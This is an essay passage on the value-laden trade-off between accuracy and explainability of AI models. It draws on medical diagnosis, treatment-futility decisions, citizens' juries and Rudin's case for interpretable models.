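Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a black box diagnoses 92% of patients correctly and an interpretable model 90%. Someone who wants as many correct diagnoses as possible will choose the black box, unless doctors make better use of the interpretable model. Someone who thinks patients are owed a reason for their diagnosis may accept the two-point loss.

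*"Just" accuracy?* takes London's point about medical uncertainty seriously, but argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses decisions to withdraw treatment, which are often disputed because it is unclear whether doctors expect the treatment to fail or are rationing it. A more accurate prognosis from a black box doesn't show which is the case, although the paper also considers the reply that greater accuracy may make up for the lack of transparency.

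The public's priorities also vary by setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries that favoured accuracy in healthcare scenarios but gave explainability equal or greater weight in other areas.

The burden of proof in Rudin's stronger rule also depends on values. If regulators wrongly ban a better black box, some people get worse predictions, but if they allow an unnecessary one, some people face decisions they cannot understand or effectively challenge. Benchmarks cannot determine how much weight each mistake deserves, because that depends on the decision the model is used to make.

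Researchers also differ over which models matter most. Those mainly concerned with courts, hospitals and lenders have good reason to work on scoring systems and GAMs, which suit the data these institutions already hold. That work would be of little use to researchers mainly concerned with the risks of large language models, who must choose between studying existing models and trying to build interpretable ones that can compete with them.
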